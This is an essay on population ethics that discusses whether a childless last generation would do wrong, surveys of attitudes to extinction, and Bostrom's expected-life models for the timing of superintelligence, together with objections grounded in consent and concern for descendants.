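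Thomas said in his talk that the asymmetry weakens the case for increasing the number of happy people in the future. But he added that, on a great many views that include it, the present generation should still make sacrifices to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

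## A generation that chooses to have no children

Thomas's comparison of long-run policies left out the deaths that extinction would normally involve, but humanity could also end without any killing. Suppose that everyone now alive freely decides to have no children. They all live as long and as well as they would have done otherwise. They have planned for their old age, so nobody lacks care or company, and the last of them dies peacefully about 120 years from now. If they had had children, 10^20 people would have followed, all with good lives:

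| | People have children | Nobody has children |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | 80 | 80 |
| 10^20 future people | 50 | — |

Under the procreation asymmetry, these people do nothing wrong. Each couple is in the same position as the couple who could have had a happy child, and everyone who exists either way is at 80 in both columns. Benatar would welcome their decision. But many people find this future terrible, and they think the asymmetry faces a serious objection because it seems to permit this choice.

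### What the objection needs

The reaction counts against the asymmetry only if people are reacting to the missing happy lives. The case leaves out most of what we normally dread about extinction, such as violent death, fear and a lonely old age, but these are hard to keep out of mind. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that most people they surveyed had pictured a catastrophe that involved a great deal of suffering and killed everyone.

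Even someone who pictures the peaceful version may be reacting to several things. Science and music would stop, and a species would disappear. People who had worked for later generations would have worked in vain. There may also seem to be something wrong with people who all cared so little about what comes after them. A person could accept the asymmetry and still regret all of this. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held something like this position in 1978. The great human adventure seemed to him worth continuing, but he regarded this as a personal preference that he couldn't derive from a principle.

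Two changes to the case help to separate these reactions. In one, ten thousand people decide to have children after all. Their descendants live on a single island, always ten thousand at a time, for the billion years or so until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If each of them lives for eighty years, that makes

10^4 × 10^9 ÷ 80 = 1.25 × 10^11 lives,

or 125 billion. Science, music and the species all survive. But this is only one life for every 800 million in the original future, so on the total view the island is almost as great a loss as extinction. Anyone who is horrified by the childless generation but fairly content with the island is not reacting mainly to the number of missing lives. A total utilitarian could reply that our feelings barely register the difference between 10^11 and 10^20. That is true, but then our feelings are also poor evidence of how bad it is to lose 10^20 lives.

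In the other variation, humans die out just as peacefully, and another species, as intelligent and happy as ours, evolves and has 10^20 good lives. On the total view, nothing is lost. Someone who still feels a loss must care about humanity in particular.

Anyone who raises this objection also has to specify whether the last generation acts wrongly or whether the outcome is bad. If they act wrongly, at least some of them were required to have children they didn't want, and even Chappell stresses how demanding that is. Keeping the island populated would take only about five thousand couples out of eight billion people, but here no couple is willing. One could conclude that the end of humanity would be an immense loss that nobody had a duty to prevent. That conclusion would conflict only with the asymmetry about value, and it wouldn't conflict with that either if the loss were something other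 than the missing happiness of people who never existed.

### Who could object to the end of humanity?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from coming into existence, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She assesses these reasons using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, and civilisation is not a person, so she counts only the harms to existing people.

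The childless generation suffers none of these harms, so on her view it does nothing wrong. She can still explain why we recoil from extinction, since nearly every realistic way for humanity to end would hurt somebody. Even a voluntary end might hurt a woman who had longed for grandchildren, although it is doubtful that her complaint could require her children to become parents. The argument therefore doesn't support any particular size or length of future. It gives people a reason to keep humanity going only as long as stopping would harm those alive at the time.

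In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to an assumption shared by Finneron-Burns and Frick, that never existing can't harm a merely possible person, who therefore has no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek think neither theory requires this assumption. They draw on Parfit's later view, which resembles McMahan's, that existing can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. Perhaps possible people have a claim to that good, even if that claim differs from an existing person's claim to a benefit.

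Allowing such claims would strengthen the objection to the childless generation only to a limited extent, because contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time and don't add them up. The claims of 10^20 possible people would then be no stronger together than the strongest of them, and we would have to compare that one claim with what a reluctant parent would give up. It might be strong enough to require somebody to have a child when they would give up nothing by doing so, but it would not give us the total view's reason to create an enormous future population.

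### Projects that need successors

The table is based on the assumption that the last generation would fare equally well with or without successors. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives reasons to doubt this. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Most of us would be dismayed, though we would not die any sooner. Part of that dismay could be about the early deaths of people who outlive us, so he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and no one has been born for a generation.

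Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist, for example, would see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to find. Scheffler thinks people might also lose interest in scholarship, the arts and even some everyday pleasures. If so, much of what makes our own lives valuable depends on there being future generations.

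This could explain some of the horror without appealing to the happiness of the unborn. But it applies less clearly to people who have chosen to be the last. The people in James's novel had lost something many of them wanted. A generation that had planned its end might instead turn to projects it could finish, as people often do when they retire. Scheffler could reply that we would find this much harder than we expect. If he is right, our case is psychologically unrealistic, because eight billion people could not live as well as before without successors. They would then have a self-interested reason to have children.

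The effect would still be tiny compared with the total view's figure. Suppose the lack of successors lowered everyone now alive from 80 to 40. The loss would be

8 × 10^9 × 40 = 3.2 × 10^11 units.

The 10^20 future lives, at 50 units each, contain 5 × 10^21 units, more than fifteen billion times as much. Our projects don't need that many successors. A cancer researcher needs patients over the coming decades, and a composer might hope for listeners over several centuries. The ten thousand islanders could fill most of these roles.

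However, Scheffler's reason applies to each generation in turn. If we have children partly so that our own projects make sense, our children will need successors for the same reason, and so on, which may lead to a very long future. The universe presumably won't support life for ever, so some generation will have to be the last, and having children only postpones the loss that generation will suffer. Defenders of the asymmetry can accept the postponement, as long as the last people have good lives overall.

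In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds that valuing something involves wanting it to last. A person who loves a musical tradition has a reason to want it to survive, apart from any benefit to future listeners. This reason doesn't depend on whether the last generation would be miserable without successors.

### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick develops a similar thought in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). On his account of conditional reasons, we have no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness, but he still thinks we have a strong reason to prevent humanity from dying out. He holds that humanity, with its capacities for language and rational thought, is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this kind of value includes preserving what has it.

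Preserving something is different from producing as much of it as possible. Someone who values tigers for their own sake wants tigers to survive, but needn't want every forest to hold as many as it can. Frick can therefore say that the childless generation lets something irreplaceable end, without saying that it deprives 10^20 people of happiness. Of the three replies, his fits best with being horrified by extinction but content with the island. It supports a long future much more clearly than a populous one. A larger population might matter because people living on several planets would be harder to wipe out, but not because each additional happy life adds to the value that Frick wants to preserve.

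His account depends heavily on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers in this debate use the word in many different ways. If it means our biological species, we would have a reason to prefer ourselves to an equally intelligent and happy species that took our place, which looks like favouritism. If it means rational life, the other species would preserve it just as well. If it means human culture, the other species would preserve it only by inheriting it from us.

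It is also unclear how much people must do for the sake of this value. A language dies when all its speakers bring up their children in another one. Many of us regret that, but few of us think the parents did wrong, even though they could have kept the language alive with moderate effort. Having a child takes far more. The survival of humanity may be a much greater good than the survival of a language, so the comparison doesn't refute Frick, but he needs to explain why his reason would be strong enough to require anyone to become a parent.

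A critic might doubt that we can separate humanity's value from the value of human lives. If humanity deserves to survive because people love each other and discover things, more love and discovery would seem better. Frick can reply that we don't treat other valuable things, such as tigers, this way. But on his account we would keep creating people for the sake of humanity's survival, since their own happiness gives us no reason to create them. That is a strange reason to have a child, though it may seem less strange to someone who thinks each generation should look after what earlier ones handed down.

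### When extinction would kill people

The childless generation is a hard case for person-affecting views because existing people lose so little, whereas in a war or a pandemic they would lose decades of life. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, accept that if we care about making lives good but not about making good lives, extinction "would not be so bad". But they are discussing extinction's long-run effects, and the interests of people now alive can by themselves justify a good deal of prevention.

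In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley make that case using standard cost-benefit analysis, in which a government compares a programme's cost with how much its citizens would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Without counting the people who would otherwise never exist, they conclude that governments should spend much more than they do on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

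An example from Greaves and colleagues shows how much depends on who counts. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the probability of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. They also estimate, conservatively in their view, that the expected number of future people is at least 10^14. Here are their figures for those people, with the same calculation for people now alive and for the population of the United States:

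| Who counts | Number of people | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | 10^14 | 50 million | $400 |
| Everyone now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 4,000 | $5 million |
| Americans now alive | 3.4 × 10^8 | 170 | About $118 million |

American government agencies typically value a prevented death at ten million dollars or more. So the system might be worth building for the sake of people now alive if all countries shared the cost, but the United States could not justify paying for it alone if it counted only its own citizens. Both figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, since many people alive now would die of other causes before an asteroid arrived. The system would also be a poor use of charitable donations. Greaves and colleagues say the best charities can save about four lives for £10,000, which is over a thousand times cheaper per life than $5 million.

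The calculation is very different for more likely disasters. If a programme reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill all Americans by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans.

Shulman and Thornley think that a government that followed this method consistently would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that counted all future lives. The two would differ on measures that do little for people now alive, such as a refuge where a few hundred people could survive a catastrophe and start again. This might save humanity, though it would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could pay for such measures to the extent that their citizens care about humanity's future and are willing to contribute. The existing-people view can support a refuge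 only to that extent, and it gives no reason against the peaceful ending, in which nobody dies early.

### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because humanity would lose its whole future if everyone died.

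In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction by asking participants to rank three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% made the greater difference. The second step adds only a quarter as many deaths as the first, so anyone who chose it judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

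The researchers randomly assigned other participants to variations of the case. One version was about zebras instead of humans, and in another the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth described a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

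| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human deaths, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | — |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | — |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | — |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they receive no prompt. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. They also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, and 95% did so when told the future would be very good.

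The sterility version is closest to the childless generation. Removing the deaths doubled the percentage in Britain, but the smaller increase in the United States could have been due to chance (p = 0.059). The disaster also took away people's ability to have children, so participants who found it uniquely bad may have been thinking of the existing people left childless, or of a last generation growing old with nobody to look after it.

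The increase with the very good future doesn't by itself show that people count happy lives that would otherwise never exist. Unlike the version without a prompt, this version also included the statement that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever" if everybody died, so participants who agreed with Frick or Scheffler would have had a reason to change their answer too. The description also combined a very long future with a very good one, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

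In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked more directly whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint. In the same study, 78% of participants thought extinction would be bad. People who agreed more strongly that a happy new person makes the world better were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.22), so most of the opposition to extinction in this sample seems to have had other reasons.

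The surveys by Coleman and colleagues, which they carried out between 2022 and 2024, provide a partial replication:

| Extinction within 100 years would be | US, 2022 (185 people) | China, 2023 (143 people) | US, 2024 (251 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% | 27% |
| Good | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even if nobody suffered. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress fits Frick's account better than the total view. The duty to future generations is ambiguous, since it could mean bringing them into existence or protecting them assuming they will exist.

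In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risks should be society's highest priority, but when people in the 2024 sample had to choose, they ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. This ranking doesn't show that they gave no weight to future lives. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, which is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, an enormous problem even on the existing-people view. Yet the median American in the 2022 sample thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. Coleman and colleagues also taught some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, but this didn't raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction. If people don't do this calculation for those alive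 today, they are unlikely to have done it for 10^20 future people.

### Do people accept the asymmetry?

In *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2020) tested the asymmetry by asking participants about a couple considering whether to have another child. Participants judged whether it would be morally relevant to the decision that the child's life would be full of suffering, and whether it would be relevant that it would be full of happiness. Nearly 75% thought that both were relevant. Only 15% held the strict asymmetry, on which only the suffering is relevant. Participants who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it, were more likely to consider the happiness relevant.

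Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that several confounding factors make the experiment invalid as a test of the asymmetry. One possible confounder is that a happy child is likely to make its parents and siblings happier, which participants may have found relevant even if the experimenter didn't intend it. The word "relevant" is also too broad, because on Thomas's view a child's expected happiness is relevant as a justifying reason. Someone who agreed with him should therefore have joined the 75%.

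In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears relies partly on theory. He lists several principles that he thinks have both robust intuitive support and strong arguments in their favour. They include Pareto, on which an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and anonymity, on which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. He also rejects the view that adding an extra life always makes things worse. The asymmetry is compatible with each of his principles individually, but it conflicts with several combinations of them. These conflicts are a better reason to doubt the asymmetry than the percentage of people who reject it, though defenders can ask whether the principles are about what is better or about what we ought to do.

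In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked about value more directly, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In two of them, participants compared populations before and after new people were added. They judged it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones, so they rejected both neutrality about happy lives and the strict asymmetry about value.

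An earlier survey by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, gave results that look much more like an asymmetry. Only 46% of participants thought that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, and only 35% thought so when the lives were good. But 69% thought that a smaller population with bad lives was better than a larger one. However, some participants said they were worried about overpopulation, so they were not keeping other things equal.

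Caviola and colleagues also investigated how people weigh happy lives against miserable ones. They asked 356 Americans what percentage of a population of a thousand would have to be happy for it to be better that the population existed. The scale ran from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss, with mild unhappiness at −1 and mild happiness at +1. The last column below is what the total view would require if people took those numbers literally:

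| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

Participants seem to have thought that a clear majority should be happy and then adjusted that figure a little for intensity. Taken alone, their answers in the first row would imply that they gave suffering about two and a half times as much weight as happiness. But in the second row, where the unhappy people were a hundred times further from zero than the happy ones, they asked for fewer happy people than the total view requires. So we can't use the answers as exchange rates for deciding how much misery a vast future may contain. The answers do show that the average participant thought happy lives could make up for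 other people's miserable ones.

People may be much less willing to cause the misery themselves. Caviola and colleagues mention a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman in which all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similar pleasure. All but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. The sample is far too small to support a firm conclusion, but it suggests that people may answer very differently when asked which world is better than when asked what we are permitted to do.

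### How much these answers can prove

The surveys somewhat support Chappell's doubt that the asymmetry is common sense. If most people think that a child's happiness is relevant and that adding happy people is good, its defenders can't assume that the burden of proof is entirely on their critics.

But the evidence depends on how the researchers asked the question. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein considers the experiments by Caviola and colleagues a strong start, but thinks they need follow-up before we can be reasonably confident about what people think. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the work for the same project, has only weak confidence in the finding that people reject the asymmetry. He expects their answers to change with the options available, and suggests that more people might accept the asymmetry when doing so would help them avoid the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers'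 judgements about Adam, Eve and Cain changed similarly when there was a third option.

Some popular answers are also hard to defend. Participants in other experiments by Caviola and colleagues thought it preferable to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, even though nobody would benefit. Encouraging participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total welfare. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion, Caviola warns against simply accepting such reactions or basing policy on them, since most participants have never considered these questions.

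Schubert and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test consists of puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong and a little arithmetic gives the right one, so people who do well on it may be more inclined to answer moral questions by adding up benefits and harms. The finding does not show that the more reflective answer is correct, because the two sides disagree partly about whether population ethics works that way.

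A better survey of this section's objection would describe the childless generation, state that nobody suffers, and ask separately whether the outcome is a loss and whether anyone acted wrongly. It would also have to ask about the island. If most participants thought the end of humanity was a terrible loss but were content with ten thousand islanders, their answers would support Frick more than the total view.

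## Building superintelligence or forgoing it for good

The childless generation gave up every life that could have followed its own. People could also give up most of a possible future without ending humanity, by deciding never to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at practically every intellectual task. They would go on having children, but there might be far fewer people over the coming ages than superintelligent technology could support, and their lives might be much less good. People alive today would also lose the chance that superintelligence might cure ageing in time to save them. But it might instead kill them all if its developers failed to align it, that is, to give it goals compatible with human survival.

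### Safety, speed and never

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that the total view favours safety over speed by an enormous margin. For someone who cares about existing people, he thought the answer depended on whether any of them could live long enough to benefit. If they couldn't, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them on average. That would be a terrible disaster, but it wouldn't completely overshadow poverty and disease. If they could, speed would matter much more, since everyone who died in the meantime would miss the benefits.

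This contrast applies to delay, not to a permanent ban. If the larger future depends on superintelligence, a ban would lose nearly as much value as extinction on the total view. A total utilitarian could therefore favour waiting ten million years for a safer system and still think never building one would be a catastrophe. On the existing-people view, a wait that long and a permanent ban are almost equally bad, because nobody now alive will be here in even two hundred years unless medicine improves enormously.

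### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom returned to the existing-people view in his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He was responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive will die as well, and that about 170,000 people die every day. Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a risky operation for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

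His simplest model has only two options, which are to build superintelligence immediately or never to build it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

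(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The general formula also allows for a difference in the quality of life. Let m0 be the annual risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the risk after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case. Building then increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0).

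If life after success were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97% to about 99%. The length of life makes a much larger difference. If quality stayed the same and superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If ordinary medicine could give us 700 years without superintelligence, an increase to 1,400 would justify a risk of at most 50%.

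In these formulas, *x* is the risk that everyone dies, not the risk that developers fail to align the system. Bostrom thinks some or all humans might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable risk of misalignment could be even higher. But his model assumes that life after a successful launch has positive quality and that failure means death, so it leaves out outcomes in which people survive but would be better off dead.

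### Waiting for a safer system

Next, Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes success more likely, but about one person in forty dies during each year of delay. Rearranging his formula for the best delay shows that we should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r),

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. When the risk is 50%, a fall of a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is well worth a year's wait. When it is 19%, the same proportional fall removes less than 2 points, which no longer makes up for the chance of dying while we wait. With his life expectancies, the formula gives these results:

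| Annual fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

In the first row, even a 50% chance of killing everyone is no reason to wait, because a year of research would lower that chance by only half a percentage point. In the last row, research lowers the risk so quickly that a few years are enough. Long delays are best when the initial risk is very high and research lowers it steadily but slowly.

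The rule depends on the current risk, not the date, so someone who recalculated every year wouldn't keep postponing the launch. But after nine years the population would include over a billion new people, whom the existing-people view left out at the start. Most of them would have many decades left and could wait longer. Bostrom warns in a footnote of a related danger. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, each new group may postpone the launch again, and a delay that nobody meant to be permanent could last indefinitely.

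### Discounting and risk aversion

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years simply because they are later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years to us now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the threshold for building now rather than never from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delays, for example from nine years to fifteen if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

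Discounting can instead favor an earlier launch if life after success would be much better than life now, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. But once life after success is so good that almost all the expected value comes from reaching it, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best time to launch.

Many people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard formula for diminishing returns, in which a parameter of zero means that each additional year is as valuable as the last. He uses 0.26, a value taken from health economics. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. Without discounting, this lowers the threshold for building now rather than never from 97% to about 93%.

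A risk-aversion parameter of about 0.8 would lower the now-or-never threshold to 50%. Someone that cautious would refuse to double their remaining lifespan if doing so carried more than about a one-in-eight chance of dying immediately. This doesn't seem eccentric, particularly for a young parent. He concludes that risk aversion and discounting change the recommended dates without overturning the basic result. That may be right about delays, but the now-or-never threshold can fall by half or more under assumptions that many people would accept.

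In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates the time before such an AI system exists from a deliberate pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have the real system to test, so he often favours a pause of months or a few years at that point, and in many scenarios he favours reaching that point sooner than we otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A breakthrough against ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would justify a longer wait. If we were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a fifty-year delay would be no more dangerous to us than a ten-year delay is now.

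### Who gains from an early launch?

These calculations use average life expectancy, but an 80-year-old and a child have different interests. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. By the formula for the best delay, someone with ten years left should want to launch in about four months, when the risk is still 48%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years, until it is 13%. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

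One could reply that somebody who reaches seventy has already had a full life, so more years would add little. Existing people would then lose much less if we forgo superintelligence, although they would still miss out on better lives. He rejects this view because we associate old age with illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people value additional time that highly when they are ill, it is hard to believe it would be worthless to them in good health. But this doesn't show that the thousandth year would be as valuable as the eightieth.

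Bostrom postpones to later work the impersonal perspective, on which future generations count even if they exist only because of our choice. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, how other civilisations might behave and whether digital minds have moral status. He doesn't think his models support any particular policy by themselves, because attempts to control the timing may backfire. For example, a pause could push development into secret military programmes, or a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban.

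### Consent and what people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom argues that this disclaimer is inadequate because a thinker is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if a dangerous AI system might arrive before the promised sequel. The paper he criticizes does invite practical conclusions, since its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as often worth accepting.

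He mainly objects that it never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because patients decide about their own operations, whereas a launch would put everyone on the operating table together. A surgeon may not operate on one patient just because most of the others on the ward want the operation, so even a majority vote would fall short of medical consent.

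Someone who wants to build superintelligence can answer that a permanent ban also has victims who never agreed to it, because it would take away some dying people's only chance of survival. But most of us distinguish between failing to rescue someone and exposing them to a new danger. An AI company that killed people who had refused the gamble would wrong them more seriously than a government would wrong the dying by preventing the company from trying to save them.

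Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the models assume. He expects that an average person would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of a catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who had just received a fatal diagnosis might feel differently. Bostrom allows that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, for instance because they care about others or misunderstand what is good for them. Haggstrom anticipates this kind of reply and considers it paternalistic to give people longer lives by taking an enormous risk that they would reject.

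This disagreement is partly about what welfare is. Someone can hold the existing-people view and also think that a person's life goes better when they get what they want, including a future for their grandchildren. The objection then applies to measuring welfare in years of life, and leaves open whether only existing people count.

### A lottery that kills 97%

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also be read as the fraction of humanity we should expect to die. Suppose a lottery killed a randomly chosen 97% of the world's population and gave everyone else 1,400 years of life. Before the draw, each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, just as it would if there were a 97% chance that everyone died and a 3% chance that everyone got 1,400 years. The two cases are equally good in a model that only adds up expected years of life, yet almost everyone would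 find the lottery monstrous.

In one respect, the gamble with everyone's life is even worse. The lottery would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and keep humanity going, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who gives any weight to humanity's survival should therefore prefer the lottery, all else being equal.

Everything else isn't equal, and a defender of the model can distinguish the cases in several ways. The lottery requires us to kill people deliberately, while the gamble allows a dangerous technology to go ahead. Egalitarians can also object that the lottery would leave a few people with vastly longer lives than the rest. Most importantly, the model shows when life expectancy increases, which doesn't imply that we may impose the risk. These replies are reasonable, but the first two depend on something other than existing people's total expected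 years, and anyone who gives the third concedes that we need more than life expectancy to decide. Diminishing returns don't remove the problem either. With a parameter of 0.26, the calculation no longer favours a lottery that kills 97% of people, but it still favours one that kills 92%.

### Caring about descendants

Existing people care about others as well as themselves. Some grandparents would accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but Bostrom thinks this is roughly offset by younger people who would accept an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom points out that the calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations.

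We can include it without giving future people any weight of their own. Suppose that each person values the continuation of humanity as much as another D years of their own life. If superintelligence kills everyone, they lose this as well as their own future. Building is then better for them than forgoing only if the risk is below

1,360 ÷ (1,400 + D).

If someone values humanity's continuation as much as the remaining 40 years of their own life (D = 40), the highest risk they should accept falls only from 97% to 94%. D would have to be 1,400 to bring it down to 49%. But if they discount future years at 3%, valuing humanity's continuation as much as their own next 40 years means they should accept a risk of at most 28%, compared with 44% if they care only about themselves. So concern for descendants makes little difference for people who value 1,400 years of life thirty-five times as much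 as 40, but a considerable difference for people who discount future years.

### What each view counts as lost

On the existing-people view, forgoing superintelligence mainly means shorter lives for us. The other views also have to compare two future populations. Thomas doesn't discuss superintelligence, but an example with invented numbers shows how his wide, hard formula applies:

| | Forgo superintelligence | Build it successfully |
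|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | 50 each | 90 each |
| Future people | 10^11 at 50 | 10^20 at 90 |

Suppose for now that building superintelligence is certain to succeed, that nobody has a bad life, and that the two columns contain entirely different future people. On the total view, the future people in the right column count for 9 × 10^21 units and those in the left column for 5 × 10^12, so forgoing superintelligence loses about 9 × 10^21 units.

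Under the wide, hard formula, there are three terms:

| Part | Calculation | Strength for building |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × 10^9 × (90 − 50) | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Equal numbers of future people | 10^11 × (90 − 50) | 4 × 10^12 |
| Excess future people | Positive welfare, so not counted | 0 |

The part for future people is more than two billion times smaller than the total view's figure, but it is still over twelve times as large as the gain to everyone now alive. So someone who holds this view has a strong reason to build superintelligence for future people's sake, even though they think nobody has a duty to create happy people. This is because there will be 10^11 future people anyway, and people with better lives could exist in their place.

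On these levels, a very long life counts as less than twice as good as an ordinary one. If welfare increased in proportion to years lived, all the gains would be much larger.

The formula also makes the loss depend on how many people there would be without superintelligence. If forgoing it led to 10^15 future lives at 50, the part for future people would rise from 4 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^16. If humanity died out peacefully after the present generation, that part would be zero. So the longer and more populous our future would be without superintelligence, the stronger our reason to build it. This is because, on the wide view, it matters how well people's lives go, provided that there will be people. On the total view, by contrast, additional good lives without superintelligence make forgoing it slightly less bad.

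On a narrow, hard view, the difference between a life at 50 and a different person's life at 90 has no weight. In this example, the view counts only the 3.2 × 10^11 units that people now alive would lose. It would also count any misery in the future without superintelligence that building it could prevent. For example, if one in twenty of the 10^11 people had a life at −20, preventing those lives would add 10^11 units in favor of building.

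Benatar would count the longer lives of existing people as a benefit, since he thinks death usually harms those who die. But he would regard the larger population as a disaster unless those people's lives contained nothing bad at all, because if superintelligence were built, being created would harm 10^20 people instead of 10^11. He would think it best to use superintelligence to help people who already exist and to have no more children.

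| View | Lost by future people if we forgo superintelligence | Lost by people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | About 9 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Wide, hard view | 4 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
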